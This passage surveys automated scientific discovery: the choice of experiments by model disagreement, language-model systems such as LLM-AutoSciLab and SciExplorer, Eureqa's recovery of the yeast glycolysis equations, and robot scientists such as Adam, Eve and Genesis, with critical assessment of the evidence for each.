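The best-known demonstration used a four-legged robot. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, gave it no description of its own body, not even the number or arrangement of its legs. According to The Future of Things' *Self Modeling Robot*, it began with random movements and recorded how far its body tilted in two directions. Its software built several models of a body that would tilt that way and found the movement for which their predictions differed most, which the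 robot then made. Science News reports that by the 16th trial the robot had worked out that it had four legs and how to lurch forward. If a leg was damaged, the same procedure could revise the model.

A program can also choose an experiment to get a good result. In the 2005 paper, Bongard and Lipson tried the algorithm on damaged robots, and each test was the program's best current attempt at walking. After a lower leg broke off, the robot walked about twice as far with ten trials as it did with 1,550 trials of an ordinary evolutionary search. The program still learned from each attempt, because a failed walk contradicted its model of the damage. But a program that chooses tests this way can stop as soon as the robot walks well enough, even if its model is wrong in ways that don't affect walking.

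### Changing several factors at once

Lipson told Communications of the ACM that the experiment on which two theories disagree most is "the most efficient experiment you can do", and contrasted this with the classical practice of varying one factor at a time. An example with two factors shows how that practice can mislead. Suppose that a gene becomes fully active only when two proteins, A and B, both attach to the DNA beside it. The gene's activity is:

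| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 1 | 1 |
| A present | 1 | 10 |

A scientist who starts with neither protein and adds each one alone sees no change, and concludes that neither matters. If she starts with both and removes one at a time, the activity drops from 10 to 1 each time. She would then credit each protein with nine units, or 18 in total, although the two together add only nine. Biologists call the reverse case synthetic lethality, in which a cell survives the loss of either of two genes but not both.

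The variables a and b stand for the two proteins, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The equations y = 1 and y = 1 + 9ab both fit the first three measurements in the table exactly. They disagree only when a and b are both 1, so a program that looks for disagreement between candidate equations will test the combination that the scientist skipped. To do this, it needs a candidate that contains the product ab. If every candidate only adds up separate effects, they all predict an activity of 1 for the combination, and the program finds no disagreement to test.

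If each of Lipson's 18 variables could only be on or off, varying one at a time would take 19 experiments. There would be 153 pairs of variables and 262,144 combinations in all, so even a fast robot couldn't try every combination. But the machine can calculate D for thousands of combinations before running any of them. Lipson's program had handled a model with seven dimensions, but in the same article Patrick Langley, one of BACON's developers, warned that running time could grow exponentially as models become more complex.

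The idea of changing several factors together predates computers. Ronald Fisher recommended it to agricultural researchers in the 1920s, using what statisticians call factorial designs. These designs follow a plan fixed in advance, whereas the newer methods revise the plan after each result.

### Values and variables

In all these examples, the program chooses values for variables that a person has supplied. It may pick the concentration of a chemical or the angle of a leg, but it doesn't decide to add a new instrument, such as a thermometer. People made that kind of choice for the double pendulum, and they would have made it for ABE.

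A person can give a program more variables than it needs and let it find out which ones matter. A program can also infer that something unmeasured is having an effect, as astronomers did when they deduced Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Both tasks are easier than thinking of a new quantity to measure, and recent systems built on language models have attempted both.

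### Language models that choose experiments

LLM-AutoSciLab uses language models to supply the rival equations and to suggest where they might disagree. Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, describe how it works. A small language model reads the results so far and proposes equations with blanks for the constants, five at a time and up to 20 in all. The program groups those with the same form and stops when a new batch hardly changes the mix. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the collection and suggests ranges of conditions that might separate the candidates. An ordinary calculation then picks points within those ranges, using this score:

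Δ(x) = standard deviation of log₁₀ f₁(x), …, log₁₀ f_K(x)

Because of the logarithms, a twofold disagreement counts the same whether the predictions are large or small. After running a few high-scoring experiments, the program refits the equations, partly with PySR. It also refits the leading equation to random resamples of the data to see how much its predictions vary. Once the predictions are stable enough, the program stops choosing experiments to distinguish between rival forms and chooses ones that reduce the remaining uncertainty within the leading form.

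Kabra and colleagues tested the system on ActiveSciBench, which they built for the purpose. The chemistry part contains 57 simulated enzyme reactions. For each experiment, the program sets seven conditions: the concentrations of two starting materials, an inhibitor and the product, the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the acidity. It gets back the speed of the reaction. Only some of the conditions matter in each task, and the program isn't told which. The easy tasks use textbook laws, including the Michaelis–Menten law, which has the same form as 10x/(2 + x). The hard ones include enzymes whose binding sites affect one another. With 60 experiments per task, the systems found the right form of equation this often:

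| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 55.6% | 22.2% | 42.9% | 35.1% |
| Disagreement over a fixed library | 77.8% | 19.2% | 0% | 31.6% |
| PySR, experiments not chosen adaptively | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 7.9% |

The second method also looks for the experiment on which rival equations disagree most, but its candidate equations come from a list of mechanisms that a person wrote beforehand. It beat the language models on the easy tasks, where the right law was probably on the list. So LLM-AutoSciLab's advantage on the hard tasks seems to come from a wider range of hypotheses, not from a better rule for choosing experiments.

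Even that advantage is uncertain, because the two methods don't seem to have been tested on the same tasks. LLM-AutoSciLab's percentages correspond to 20 successes in 57 tasks, 21 of which were hard. The library method's correspond to 12 successes in 38 tasks, only three of which were hard. On the easy and medium tasks together, the library method did slightly better, with 12 successes in 35 tasks against 11 in 36.

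The program also had help that would not be available in a laboratory, because its memory could include scores comparing its current equation with the true one. If an earlier equation in the run had clearly scored better, the program kept it as its final answer. The main runs had no measurement noise, and another language model judged whether each equation had the right form.

The second part of ActiveSciBench gives stronger evidence that choosing experiments helps. In each of its 45 simulated gene networks, the program must work out which genes activate or repress which others by turning genes up or down. With 20 experiments per network, LLM-AutoSciLab recovered 14 of the 45 networks exactly. A method that picked the experiments with the most uncertain outcomes recovered two, and one that picked experiments at random recovered one. When Kabra and colleagues removed only LLM-AutoSciLab's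 ability to choose experiments by disagreement, its scores dropped on every benchmark. However, moderate noise sharply reduced the number of networks it recovered exactly.

SciExplorer leaves the choice of experiment entirely to a language model, with no formula for disagreement. In *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models*, Nägele and Marquardt (2025) gave GPT-5 a simulated physical system, a tool for running experiments on it, tools for writing code and plotting results, and a limit of 100 steps. For a double pendulum with friction, they told it only that the system had two coordinates. It could choose the starting positions and velocities and how long to observe the system. In a typical run, it plotted a few trajectories, looked for features such as symmetry or decay, proposed terms for an equation, fitted them and checked the result against the experiments.

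Nägele and Marquardt ran SciExplorer five times on each mechanical system, and for all but three systems, at least one run found the correct equations. It also did well on most of the simulated waves. In some tasks it could see only one particle, which was being pulled by hidden ones, and it used the frequencies in the visible particle's motion to estimate how many hidden particles there were. It struggled most with systems unlike any in physics textbooks, such as a particle moving through an arbitrary force field, which suggests it was partly recognizing systems it already knew.

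It is unclear how much SciExplorer gained from choosing its own experiments. For comparison, Nägele and Marquardt gave a language model plots from the same number of random experiments, and it failed to find the right equations. But they also took away its tools for coding and plotting, so either change could explain the failure. A fair test would have kept the tools and randomised only the experiments.

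### How the choice goes wrong

Disagreement can reveal only the errors that the candidates don't share. If none of the equations for a reaction contains temperature, each predicts the same speed at 20 degrees as at 37. D is then the same at both temperatures, so it can't guide the program to vary the temperature, even if temperature strongly affects the reaction.

If all the candidate equations are wrong, using them to choose experiments can be worse than having no candidates. Kabra and colleagues also used NewtonBench, a collection of physics problems whose laws its creators altered so that language models couldn't recite them. The library method found the right form in 11.1% of these problems, while PySR, using experiments chosen without any hypotheses, found it in 24.1%. The likely reason is that the altered laws weren't in the library, so the program used its experiments to distinguish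 between equations that were all wrong.

Bongard and Lipson list two signs of trouble. If no model fits all the data, the true system may lie outside the search or behave inconsistently. If no test makes the models' predictions differ, some part of the system may be out of reach of every available test. But the predictions will also match if the models are all correct or are near-copies of one another. Two of the hidden machines can even have different internal rules and still give the same answer to every string. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the available measurements can't fix the model uniquely, and no method of choosing among those measurements can help. Bongard and Lipson checked for a shared error by running a new test at the end and comparing the result with the model's prediction. A few randomly chosen experiments along the way would also check for shared errors,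 and they might vary something that every model leaves out.

Noise causes a different problem because it can lead to overfitted equations, such as the cubic, whose predictions can differ greatly a short distance from the data. A program that keeps these equations among its candidates will find large disagreements there and run experiments to test equations it should have discarded for their length.

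Dividing by σ² in the formula for D also guards against choosing conditions where the predictions differ but the instrument can't tell them apart. LLM-AutoSciLab's score has no such term. It treats the gap between predictions of 0.001 and 0.01 as equal to the gap between 1 and 10, although an instrument with an error of 0.2 could separate only the second pair. This did no harm in the main runs, which had no noise, but in a laboratory it could lead the program to choose conditions where there is almost nothing to measure.

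The experiment on which the models' predictions differ most can be too hard to learn from. If a result is so unexpected that every model fails equally badly, the program can't tell which models are closer to the truth, so it can't select the better ones to evolve. Zykov, Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Co-evolutionary Variance Can Guide Physical Testing in Evolutionary System Identification*, found that this happened when they didn't control the difficulty of the tests. One remedy is to choose tests on which the predictions differ less until some models start to do better than others. Another is to set a difficult result aside and bring it back once the models have improved enough for it to be useful.

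Finally, the experiment with the highest score may be impossible or dangerous. The disagreement between 10x/(2 + x) and 6.67(1 − 2^−x) keeps growing as x increases, so the program will always choose the highest concentration allowed. At that concentration, the chemical might not dissolve, or it might kill the cells. A robot that picks the movement on which its models differ most may break one of its legs. Experiments can also change the system under study, so that later results no longer describe the same system as earlier ones.

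The usual solution is for people to set limits and for the program to search within them, perhaps dividing D by the cost of each experiment. Setting a safe range for each chemical separately isn't enough, because two chemicals that are harmless alone can be toxic together, and a program designed to try untested combinations is likely to mix them.

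## The yeast metabolism test

In a 2011 study in Physical Biology, Schmidt and colleagues tested Eureqa on a simulated yeast cell, a set of seven equations for how yeast breaks down sugar. Because the cell was simulated, Eureqa could try any mixture of chemicals on it without killing it.

### Seven substances and a cycle

Glycolysis is the chain of reactions by which a cell breaks down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's other work. In yeast without oxygen, the concentrations of the substances in the chain can rise and fall regularly, about once a minute, a pattern called glycolytic oscillations.

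The rhythm comes from feedback. The cell spends two ATP molecules to start breaking down each glucose molecule and regains up to four in later steps. If ATP only sped up its own production, its level would be highly unstable, according to APS Physics' *Untangling energy metabolism*. But ATP also inhibits PFK, an enzyme near the start of the chain. In a study by Gehrmann and colleagues that the article describes, this inhibition steadied the ATP level but could cause oscillations when the cell took in a lot of energy. When ATP is plentiful, the early steps slow down and glucose accumulates. ATP then runs low, the inhibition lifts, and the cell uses the glucose in a burst that restores the ATP.

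Wolf and Heinrich proposed the model, as *Distilling identifiable and interpretable dynamic models from biological data* records. Daniels and Nemenman (2015), in *Efficient Inference of Parsimonious Phenomenological Models of Cellular Dynamics*, list the standard equations and constants. Concentrations are in millimoles per litre and time is in minutes. The rate at which the cell uses up glucose is

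v = 100·S₁·S₆ / (1 + (S₆/0.52)⁴)

and the seven equations are:

| Variable | Substance | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | Glucose | 2.5 − v |
| S₂ | Triose phosphates | 2v − 6·S₂(1 − S₅) − 12·S₂S₅ |
| S₃ | 1,3-bisphosphoglycerate | 6·S₂(1 − S₅) − 16·S₃(4 − S₆) |
| S₄ | Pyruvate and acetaldehyde in the cell | 16·S₃(4 − S₆) − 100·S₄S₅ − 13(S₄ − S₇) |
| S₅ | NADH, which carries electrons | 6·S₂(1 − S₅) − 100·S₄S₅ − 12·S₂S₅ |
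| S₆ | ATP | −2v + 32·S₃(4 − S₆) − 1.28·S₆ |
| S₇ | Pyruvate and acetaldehyde outside the cell | 1.3(S₄ − S₇) − 1.8·S₇ |

The numerator of v contains both glucose and ATP because the reaction needs both. The fourth power in the denominator represents the inhibition. For a given amount of glucose, v is highest when ATP is at about 0.4, and it is more than 30 times lower when ATP is at 2. 4 − S₆ is the amount of ADP, the spent form of ATP, since the two always add up to 4 in the model.

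### Repairing, pruning and starting from nothing

The simulated measurements contained a random error of 10%, according to Vanderbilt University. Daniels and Nemenman write that the measurements included rates of change as well as concentrations. Having the rates makes the problem much easier, because a program that knows how fast ATP is changing and the concentrations of all seven substances can look for the ATP equation without knowing the other six equations.

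The program also chose its own experiments, picking those on which its candidate models disagreed. Each experiment set the starting concentrations in the simulation and then let it run. Glucose could start anywhere from 0.15 to 1.60 and ATP from 0.14 to 2.67, and Daniels and Nemenman later used the same ranges. A computer can set all seven concentrations at once. With real yeast, an experimenter can add glucose to the surrounding liquid but has no comparable way to set the NADH inside a cell.

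Schmidt and colleagues gave the program three tasks, which the ATP equation can illustrate. In the first, the program repaired an approximate model. Suppose a biologist had left out the inhibition and written v as 100·S₁·S₆. Refitting the constant would only lower it from 100 until the errors at high and low ATP roughly balanced, so the program has to change the form of the equation.

The second task was to prune a model with too many terms. Fitting noisy data would give an unnecessary NADH term in the ATP equation a small coefficient. The program can't identify such terms by coefficient size alone, because the real term 1.28·S₆ also has a small coefficient. It has to find which terms it can remove without making the predictions worse.

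In the third task, the program had only the data and the building blocks. Communications of the ACM reports that the search started from about 1,000 random equations.

The program reliably corrected both kinds of faulty model. It could also find the whole model from scratch, though Schmidt and colleagues claim this only for "certain cases". It handled high noise for most, but not all, of the seven variables.

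Its models also predicted better than ordinary (parametric) regression and neural networks. The test favoured symbolic regression because the equations that generated the data were among those it could express, while a neural network could only approximate them. Ordinary regression would have done well if someone had supplied the right form. The comparison therefore shows how much it helps to find the right form when a short one exists, but it provides little evidence about how the methods would compare on data from a cell, which may not follow any such equation.

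### The recovered ATP equation

The most detailed published example comes from a talk at a physics meeting in Portland in March 2010. Wikswo, Schmidt and colleagues (2010), in *Automated Probing and Inference of Analytical Models for Metabolic Network Dynamics*, reported that the program had found all seven equations in several hours and printed the most complicated one, for ATP. With its brackets multiplied out, the standard version is

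dS₆/dt = −1.28·S₆ − 200·S₁S₆/(1 + 13.68·S₆⁴) + 128·S₃ − 32·S₃S₆

The recovered equation has the same terms, with these constants:

| Term | Standard | Recovered | Difference in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₆ | −1.28 | −1.12 | 12.5% |
| S₁S₆, top of the fraction | −200 | −192.24 | 3.9% |
| S₆⁴, bottom of the fraction | 13.68 | 12.50 | 8.6% |
| S₃ | 128 | 124.92 | 2.4% |
| S₃S₆ | −32 | +31.69 | 1.0% |

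The plus sign in the last row is almost certainly a misprint. With a minus, the last two terms combine to give 31.69·S₃(3.94 − S₆), which puts the total of ATP and ADP at 3.94, very close to the true value of 4. With a plus, the cell would make ATP faster the more it already had, and it would never run out of ADP. The abstract also mislabels S₃ as the pool of pyruvate and acetaldehyde, which is S₄ in the standard model. The equation correctly uses S₃, which is 1,3-bisphosphoglycerate, the substance that turns ADP into ATP in this model.

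Wikswo and colleagues report errors of 0 to 14.5% on 26 parameters across all seven equations. The standard equations also have 26 constants when multiplied out, but the model behind them has only 14. For example, the number 13.68 appears in the equations for glucose, triose phosphates and ATP because all three contain v, and the program had to estimate the number separately each time. The program does not report that the three terms describe one reaction, or that ATP and ADP have a fixed total. A biologist can work out both by comparing and factoring the equations, but only if she knows what to look for.

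Jenkins, one of the biologists on the team, did know. He told Science News that he first looked for a term describing how the amount of one molecule limits sugar transport in the cell, because it is very hard to estimate in practice. "They had nailed it," he said. His description best fits the inhibition by ATP, which appears in the denominator of the fraction in v.

### What stayed constant

Schmidt and colleagues also searched for an invariant, as Schmidt and Lipson had done with the pendulum. They report that the one they found gave accurate reaction kinetics and sensitivity coefficients, which measure how strongly the system responds to a change in one of its constants. The 2010 abstract gives an example:

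−k₁N₂ + K₂v₁ + k₂S₁A₃ − (k₄ − k₅v₁)A₃⁴ + k₆ ≈ 0

Here N₂ is NADH, A₃ is ATP, and the k's are constants that the program fitted, not those of the model.

This can't be a conserved quantity in the way energy is. A frictionless pendulum that starts with a hard push has more energy than one that starts with a gentle push, and that difference persists. In Daniels and Nemenman's simulations, however, the yeast model settled onto the same cycle within minutes from every starting point shown. A quantity that varies smoothly with the concentrations and never changes over time would therefore have the same value for all those starting points, so it would be as uninformative as the answer 42.

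The expression may instead be mostly a rearranged rate law. The formula for v can be written as

v + 13.68·v·S₆⁴ − 100·S₁S₆ = 0

If v₁ in the abstract is the same rate, three terms of the invariant have exactly this form, so it isn't surprising that the team could derive kinetics from them. The remaining terms (NADH, the fourth power of ATP and a constant) have no counterpart in the rate law. They could be small or reflect a relationship that holds roughly while the cell is on its cycle. Wikswo and colleagues called such expressions "new and potentially useful". A rearranged rate law would not be a new conservation law, though it could well be useful to someone who didn't have the original.

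### How blind the test was

Press accounts disagree about who produced the data. Vanderbilt University credits Jenkins and Vallabhajosyula, who worked on the biological side. According to Science News, Wikswo and Jenkins gave Lipson the seven equations, and Lipson and Schmidt generated the data without knowing what the equations described. Communications of the ACM wrongly calls the data experimental.

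If Science News is right, the people who ran the search already knew the equations, which matters most for the choice of building blocks. Vallabhajosyula stressed that the software started with only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Those are exactly the operations the seven equations require, so leaving out everything else was a large hint. Lipson's group had no such hint with bacterial data from Gürol Süel, the biologist who could not interpret Eureqa's equations. They supplied sine and cosine but not time delays, and the first results made no sense.

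The model's inhibition term was also convenient because it uses the fourth power of ATP, which a program can build by squaring ATP and then squaring the result. If the power had been 3.7, no finite combination of the four operations would have matched the term exactly. Biochemists often get fractional powers when they fit such terms to real enzymes.

The program also had data on every variable, which no one working with living yeast has. Experimenters usually follow the oscillation through NADH because it glows under ultraviolet light, and most of the other substances are hard to track from second to second. Daniels and Nemenman read the 2011 study as showing that recovering the true structure takes about 10,000 measurements. The test established that the search could handle a coupled, strongly non-linear system of seven equations despite noise, which David Waltz of Columbia University called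 "a tour de force" in Science News. It provided no new facts about yeast and left open whether anyone could collect such data from a cell.

### Predicting with three of the seven

*Automated adaptive inference of phenomenological dynamical models* (Daniels and Nemenman, 2015) describes a program that looks for a phenomenological model of a system rather than its true equations. Such a model reproduces the system's behaviour, but its terms need not correspond to real parts. Bryan Daniels and Ilya Nemenman, the physicist who had reviewed AI Feynman, named the program Sir Isaac because it had worked out the law of gravity from simulated orbits. It received only each object's distance from the sun over time, and it added a hidden variable that served as velocity.

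Sir Isaac works through a fixed series of models rather than searching freely. Each model adds an interaction or a hidden variable to the one before. For yeast, the models used S-shaped curves that level off, as the speeds of many biochemical reactions do. The program fits the models in turn and picks the most probable one given the data. This calculation penalises constants the data don't support.

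Daniels and Nemenman gave the algorithm 40 noisy measurements of three of the seven substances, each taken at a single moment in a run from a different starting point. For new starting points from the same range, the correlation between the predicted and true concentrations was 0.9. When the range was twice as wide, the correlation fell to just over 0.6, so the predictions explained only a little more than a third of the variation.

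The chosen model had about 65 constants, and the data determined only about 35 of them. It had six variables, three of them hidden. Daniels and Nemenman suggest that six is the number to expect from a system with seven variables and one conservation law. Since the invariant from 2011 can't be an exact conservation law, the match may be a coincidence.

By their estimate, the 2011 study used around 20,000 measurements, about 500 times as many as Sir Isaac, and each covered all seven substances. Sir Isaac needed far less data, but it did a different job. Schmidt and colleagues recovered the equations, whereas Sir Isaac produced a model whose hidden variables need not match any substance in the cell.

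The case for accepting this is stronger in another of Daniels and Nemenman's examples, a simulated immune receptor with five sites where a phosphate group can attach. The true model has 32 equations and 52 constants. When they fitted those constants to noisy data, the true model made the worst predictions of the three they compared, because there were too few data to determine its constants. A five-constant formula written by hand did best with fewer than 100 measurements, and Sir Isaac's model overtook it with more data.

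Nemenman didn't expect the program to take over the scientist's role. In *Biophysicists take small step in quest for 'robot scientist'* (2015), he says a machine can't be given intuition, "at least for now", and that people find it easier to generalise from models of specific systems than from raw data. He and Daniels compare this kind of generalising with Robert Hooke's work on springs. An equation for one spring explained little about where its force came from, but Hooke saw that all springs obeyed equations of the same kind. Physicists used his law for centuries before they could relate it to atoms.

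Their other paper shows that a model can predict the yeast's normal rhythm well even when its form is badly wrong. It used a faster method, which applies when the rates of change are known and needed only tens of measurements. When those measurements came from the first five minutes of each run, much of the data lay on or near the cycle, and linear equations predicted the rates slightly better than the non-linear models did. The linear equations failed only when all the measurements came from the very start of each run, before the system had begun to settle, so exposing the error takes experiments that push the cell far from its normal rhythm.

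### Later methods and larger systems

The yeast model has become a standard benchmark. Some methods attempt only part of the problem. *Model-free inference of direct network interactions from nonlinear collective dynamics* and *Robust Model-Free Identification of the Causal Networks Underlying Complex Nonlinear Systems* describe ways to identify which substances directly affect which others without finding the equations.

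Sparse regression can now recover the equations themselves. Fractions such as v were the obstacle, as with the protein that blocks its own gene. Zhu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Data‐Driven Identification of Rational Nonlinear Dynamics in Biochemical Networks*, build on a way round this. The protein's equation, with k = 10 and d = 1, is dx/dt = 10/(1 + x²) − x. Multiplying both sides by 1 + x² and moving everything to the left gives

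dx/dt + x²·(dx/dt) + x + x³ − 10 = 0

The equation no longer contains a fraction and is now a sum of terms that equals zero. The program builds a library of powers of x and the same powers multiplied by dx/dt, calculates each term from the data, and searches for the combination that always equals zero. Zhu and colleagues find this combination with singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that identifies which combinations of a table's columns vary most and least.

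On the yeast model, their method and two older versions of sparse regression all found exactly the right terms:

| Method | Time in seconds | Relative error in the constants |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 74 | 0.00000024 |
| SINDy-PI | 352 | 0.00000015 |
| Implicit-SINDy | 2,536 | 0.00063 |

The new method is faster than SINDy-PI but slightly less accurate. Errors this small are possible only when the data contain practically no noise, so they can't be compared with Eureqa's errors of 0 to 14.5%. A person also chose the library of terms, which had to include every product in the seven equations.

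These times are relevant to Patrick Langley's warning that the running time could grow exponentially. He considered the 2011 study technically solid but asked in Communications of the ACM what would happen with hundreds of interacting equations. Zhu and colleagues' method took about a hundredth of a second on a bacterial model with two variables, and over 6,000 times as long on the yeast model, which has seven. The yeast equations also contain higher powers, which accounts for some of the increase.

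The problem is easier when someone has measured every variable and every rate, because a program can then search for each of a hundred equations separately. But each search has more variables to choose from. Once the fraction is multiplied out, the ATP equation contains S₃·S₆⁵, a product of six factors. A library of all products of up to six factors has 1,716 terms for seven variables and about 1.7 billion for a hundred. The number of terms grows more slowly than exponentially, but a complete library still becomes too large to use long before the 100,000 equations that Wikswo expected for a mammalian cell.

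Sir Isaac avoids the worst of this because it tests only the models in its series, and their number grows much more slowly as variables are added. A program that looks for the real equations needs another way to exclude most of the possible terms. Biologists can exclude them when they know which substances react with each other, as they do for much of glycolysis, but then the program relies on prior knowledge.

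## Connecting the program to a robotic laboratory

A search needs data even after biologists have used their knowledge to narrow it. The simulated yeast cell returned data immediately on request, but real yeast takes days to grow, and a program can monitor it only through pumps, lamps and cameras, any of which may fail without warning.

Laboratories had automated equipment before they had machines that could choose experiments. In *What is Automated Science?*, Robert Murphy compares this equipment to the drive-by-wire controls that preceded self-driving cars, because it carries out electronic commands while a scientist typically decides which experiments to do. A robot scientist, by contrast, forms hypotheses, chooses and physically runs experiments, and revises the hypotheses. A self-driving laboratory also chooses its own experiments, but within a set domain and often only to optimise a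 result.

### Once around the loop

To test whether yeast without a certain gene responds differently to a nutrient, a program first writes a machine-readable request that lists the yeast strain, the nutrient and its concentration, the number of copies of the experiment, the temperature and the times of the readings. A robot will dispense an absurd quantity that a technician would question. When OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, they used software to reject any design that the equipment could not run. Two faulty designs out of 480 still got through, as Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. In one, GPT-5 had converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, and every well on the plate contained only glucose and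 ribose.

The robot then moves the liquids, usually into a plastic plate with 96 or 384 wells. On some early plates in the GPT-5 project, the results from supposedly identical wells varied by more than 40%. After staff diluted some stock solutions and changed others that were forming solid particles, the typical variation fell to 17%. For an average of four copies of each mixture, these changes reduced the uncertainty from about 20% to about 9%. Before them, the program had little chance of detecting that one mixture was 10% better than another.

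Next the cells have to grow, which gives any contamination time to spread. If normal yeast gets into a well that holds a mutant unable to grow, the well turns cloudy and the program infers that the missing gene was unnecessary. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* highlights a 2022 system for keeping mammalian cells free of contamination over a long period, which suggests that this is hard to do. Delays can also alter an experiment. In the GPT-5 project, reactions meant to run for 20 hours sometimes ran for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, and GPT-5 did not receive the actual times until the fourth of its six rounds.

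To measure growth, a plate reader shines light through each well and calculates the optical density:

OD = log₁₀(I₀ / I)

Here I₀ is the light entering the culture and I is the light leaving it, so a cloudier culture has a higher density. Suppose the plate reader measures I₀ only in the morning and the lamp then dims by 5%. A culture with a true density of 0.50 would now read 0.52, as if it had grown about 4% more. If the robot measured the normal yeast in the morning and the mutant in the afternoon, the program would attribute this difference to the missing gene. Growing both on the same plate, in mixed positions, makes drift affect them about equally.

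Software then has to decide whether to accept the reading, which is difficult to automate because a surprising result could be either a fault or a discovery. According to King, one ability that more autonomous systems will need is telling a failed theory from a failed experiment. A bad reading can do more damage in a closed loop than in an ordinary experiment, because the program changes its model to fit the reading and may then use its next experiments to study an effect that doesn't exist. Repeating a surprising experiment on another plate takes fewer resources than pursuing a false result.

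Finally, the program updates its model and sends the next request. If each experiment takes four days and the program waits for each result before requesting the next, it can complete only about 90 in a year. Robots therefore run experiments in batches. Since the program chooses each batch before any of its results are in, it has to avoid filling the batch with near-copies of one informative experiment.

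### Testing hypotheses about yeast genes

King's group built Adam to find the genes for orphan enzymes, which yeast is known to have although no one knows which genes encode them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes Adam's freezer, incubators, plate readers and liquid handlers, which were served by three robotic arms. Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, each typically lasting four days. According to *Representation of research hypotheses*, it could make more than 200,000 observations a day. All were measurements of how much light passed through a culture.

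King's *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robo Scientists* describes how Adam investigated one orphan enzyme, 2-aminoadipate transaminase, a possible target for antifungal drugs. Adam's database contained a rat gene for the enzyme. Adam compared the rat protein with yeast proteins, found three similar ones, and hypothesised that each of their genes encoded the enzyme. It then took three yeast strains from the freezer, each lacking one of the genes, and grew them with chemicals involved in the enzyme's reaction.

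Removing a gene can slow yeast down for many reasons, so the important comparison is between how the mutant and normal yeast respond to the chemical:

effect = (mutant with − mutant without) − (normal with − normal without)

Suppose the chemical raises growth from 1.00 to 1.10 in normal yeast and from 0.95 to 0.98 in the mutant. The effect is 0.03 − 0.10, or −0.07. If the mutant were slower by the same amount in both conditions, the effect would be zero. Differences this small are easy to miss, so Adam grew many copies in a layout that balanced their positions on the plate, and used machine learning to judge whether each difference was real. It chose experiments based on the probability of each hypothesis and the price of the chemicals, aiming to eliminate all but one hypothesis as cheaply as possible.

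Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Sparkes and colleagues report that its experiments confirmed 12 of them with high confidence. They verified three of the 12 by hand and found evidence for another six in the literature. In Scientific American, King writes instead that Adam confirmed all 20, of which seven were already known to biologists, 12 were new and one appeared to be wrong. The hand experiments showed that all three candidate genes encode the same enzyme, 2-aminoadipate transaminase, which is probably why no one had found its gene before. King knew of no attempt outside his group to reproduce the results.

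The mistaken conclusion concerned the gene YIL033C. Adam predicted that it encoded a glutaminase enzyme and tested this with 11 chemicals, and the results agreed with the prediction. But the gene encodes part of a protein kinase that helps to regulate metabolism, and this could also explain how the mutant grew. Adam's model did not include kinases, so Adam could not generate that explanation, however accurate its measurements were. Sparkes and colleagues add that the gene may have both functions.

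*A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes Adam's loop as free of human intervention apart from maintenance and supplies. But King writes of his own machine that the hardware and software often broke down and that people still had to help the software modules work together. He maintains, though, that forming and confirming the hypotheses required no human effort.

In *Closed-loop cycles of experiment design, execution, and learning* (2019), Coutant, Roper and colleagues moved from single genes to a network. They studied the diauxic shift, when yeast runs out of glucose and switches to living on the ethanol it made earlier. Their programs sent machine-readable requests to Eve, a second robot that King's group had built for drug screening.

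In the first cycle, software extended a published model of the shift, using existing data on gene activity. In the second, two programs chose 80 genes to remove. One of them picked genes whose activity in the model differed most from what the observed growth implied. Eve grew yeast strains that each lacked one of these genes and, for comparison, strains that each lacked one of 80 regulatory genes picked at random. The team refined one copy of the model with the chosen experiments and another with the random ones. For the third cycle, software selected the 81 strains for which the two copies' predictions differed most. The copy refined with chosen experiments predicted the growth of these strains significantly better. This is good evidence that choosing experiments helps refine models of living cells, because the same robot ran equal numbers of chosen and random experiments.

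The final model had 92 more genes and 1,048 more interactions than the published one. *Closed-loop cycles* presents these as a substantial addition to knowledge of the shift, but they must have come from the first cycle's analysis of existing data rather than from Eve's experiments, because the refinement program could only remove interactions in the second cycle. Coutant and colleagues say that their cycles were not fully automated, unlike Adam's.

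### From Wikswo's chip to Genesis

Eve measured little besides growth. Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2024) say in *Genesis* that this greatly limited what the diauxic-shift study could reveal. King's group designed Genesis, his third robot scientist, to measure about 100 small molecules inside yeast cells and the activity of about 6,000 genes. Its central hardware comes from Wikswo.

In 2011 Wikswo's group proposed putting a chip under Eureqa's control. It later developed the MicroFormulator, which mixes solutions so that the drug concentration in each well of a plate can rise and fall over time, as it would in an animal. In 2020 King recruited Wikswo to turn the device into the hardware for Genesis, according to Vanderbilt University's *Wikswo, VIIBRE team on track to build third-generation ‘self-driving lab’*. The US National Science Foundation gave Wikswo $1 million to build a version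 at Vanderbilt.

King wanted miniature chemostats, vessels in which a pump adds fresh nutrients while the same volume of liquid flows out. If the vessel holds V millilitres and F millilitres flow through each hour, the number of cells X changes at the rate

dX/dt = (μ − F/V)·X

where μ is the cells' growth rate. If they grow faster than F/V, they multiply until food runs short and growth slows. The population settles when μ equals F/V, so the program can set the growth rate by setting the pump. In a closed well, by contrast, food, waste and gene activity keep changing, which makes the results harder to interpret.

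The pump also adds a source of error. With V = 1 and F = 0.2, the cells grow at a rate of 0.2 per hour. If a partly blocked tube reduces the flow to 0.15, growth slows by a quarter, and the program may wrongly attribute the change to the drug it is testing. Contamination is a greater danger in long experiments. A contaminant whose growth rate exceeds the yeast's by 0.1 per hour can increase from one cell in 10,000 to half the population in about four days.

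The published targets for Genesis are far beyond what Tiukova and colleagues had built by August 2024:

| Feature | Target | State in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bioreactors | About 1,000, in 21 units of 48 | 12 working at Chalmers University in Sweden |
| Experimental cycles | 1,000 a day | Not yet running |
| Measurements of small molecules | 10,000 a day | Five seconds per sample in trials, but not fully connected to the bioreactors |
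| Gene activity | About 6,000 genes | Not yet connected |
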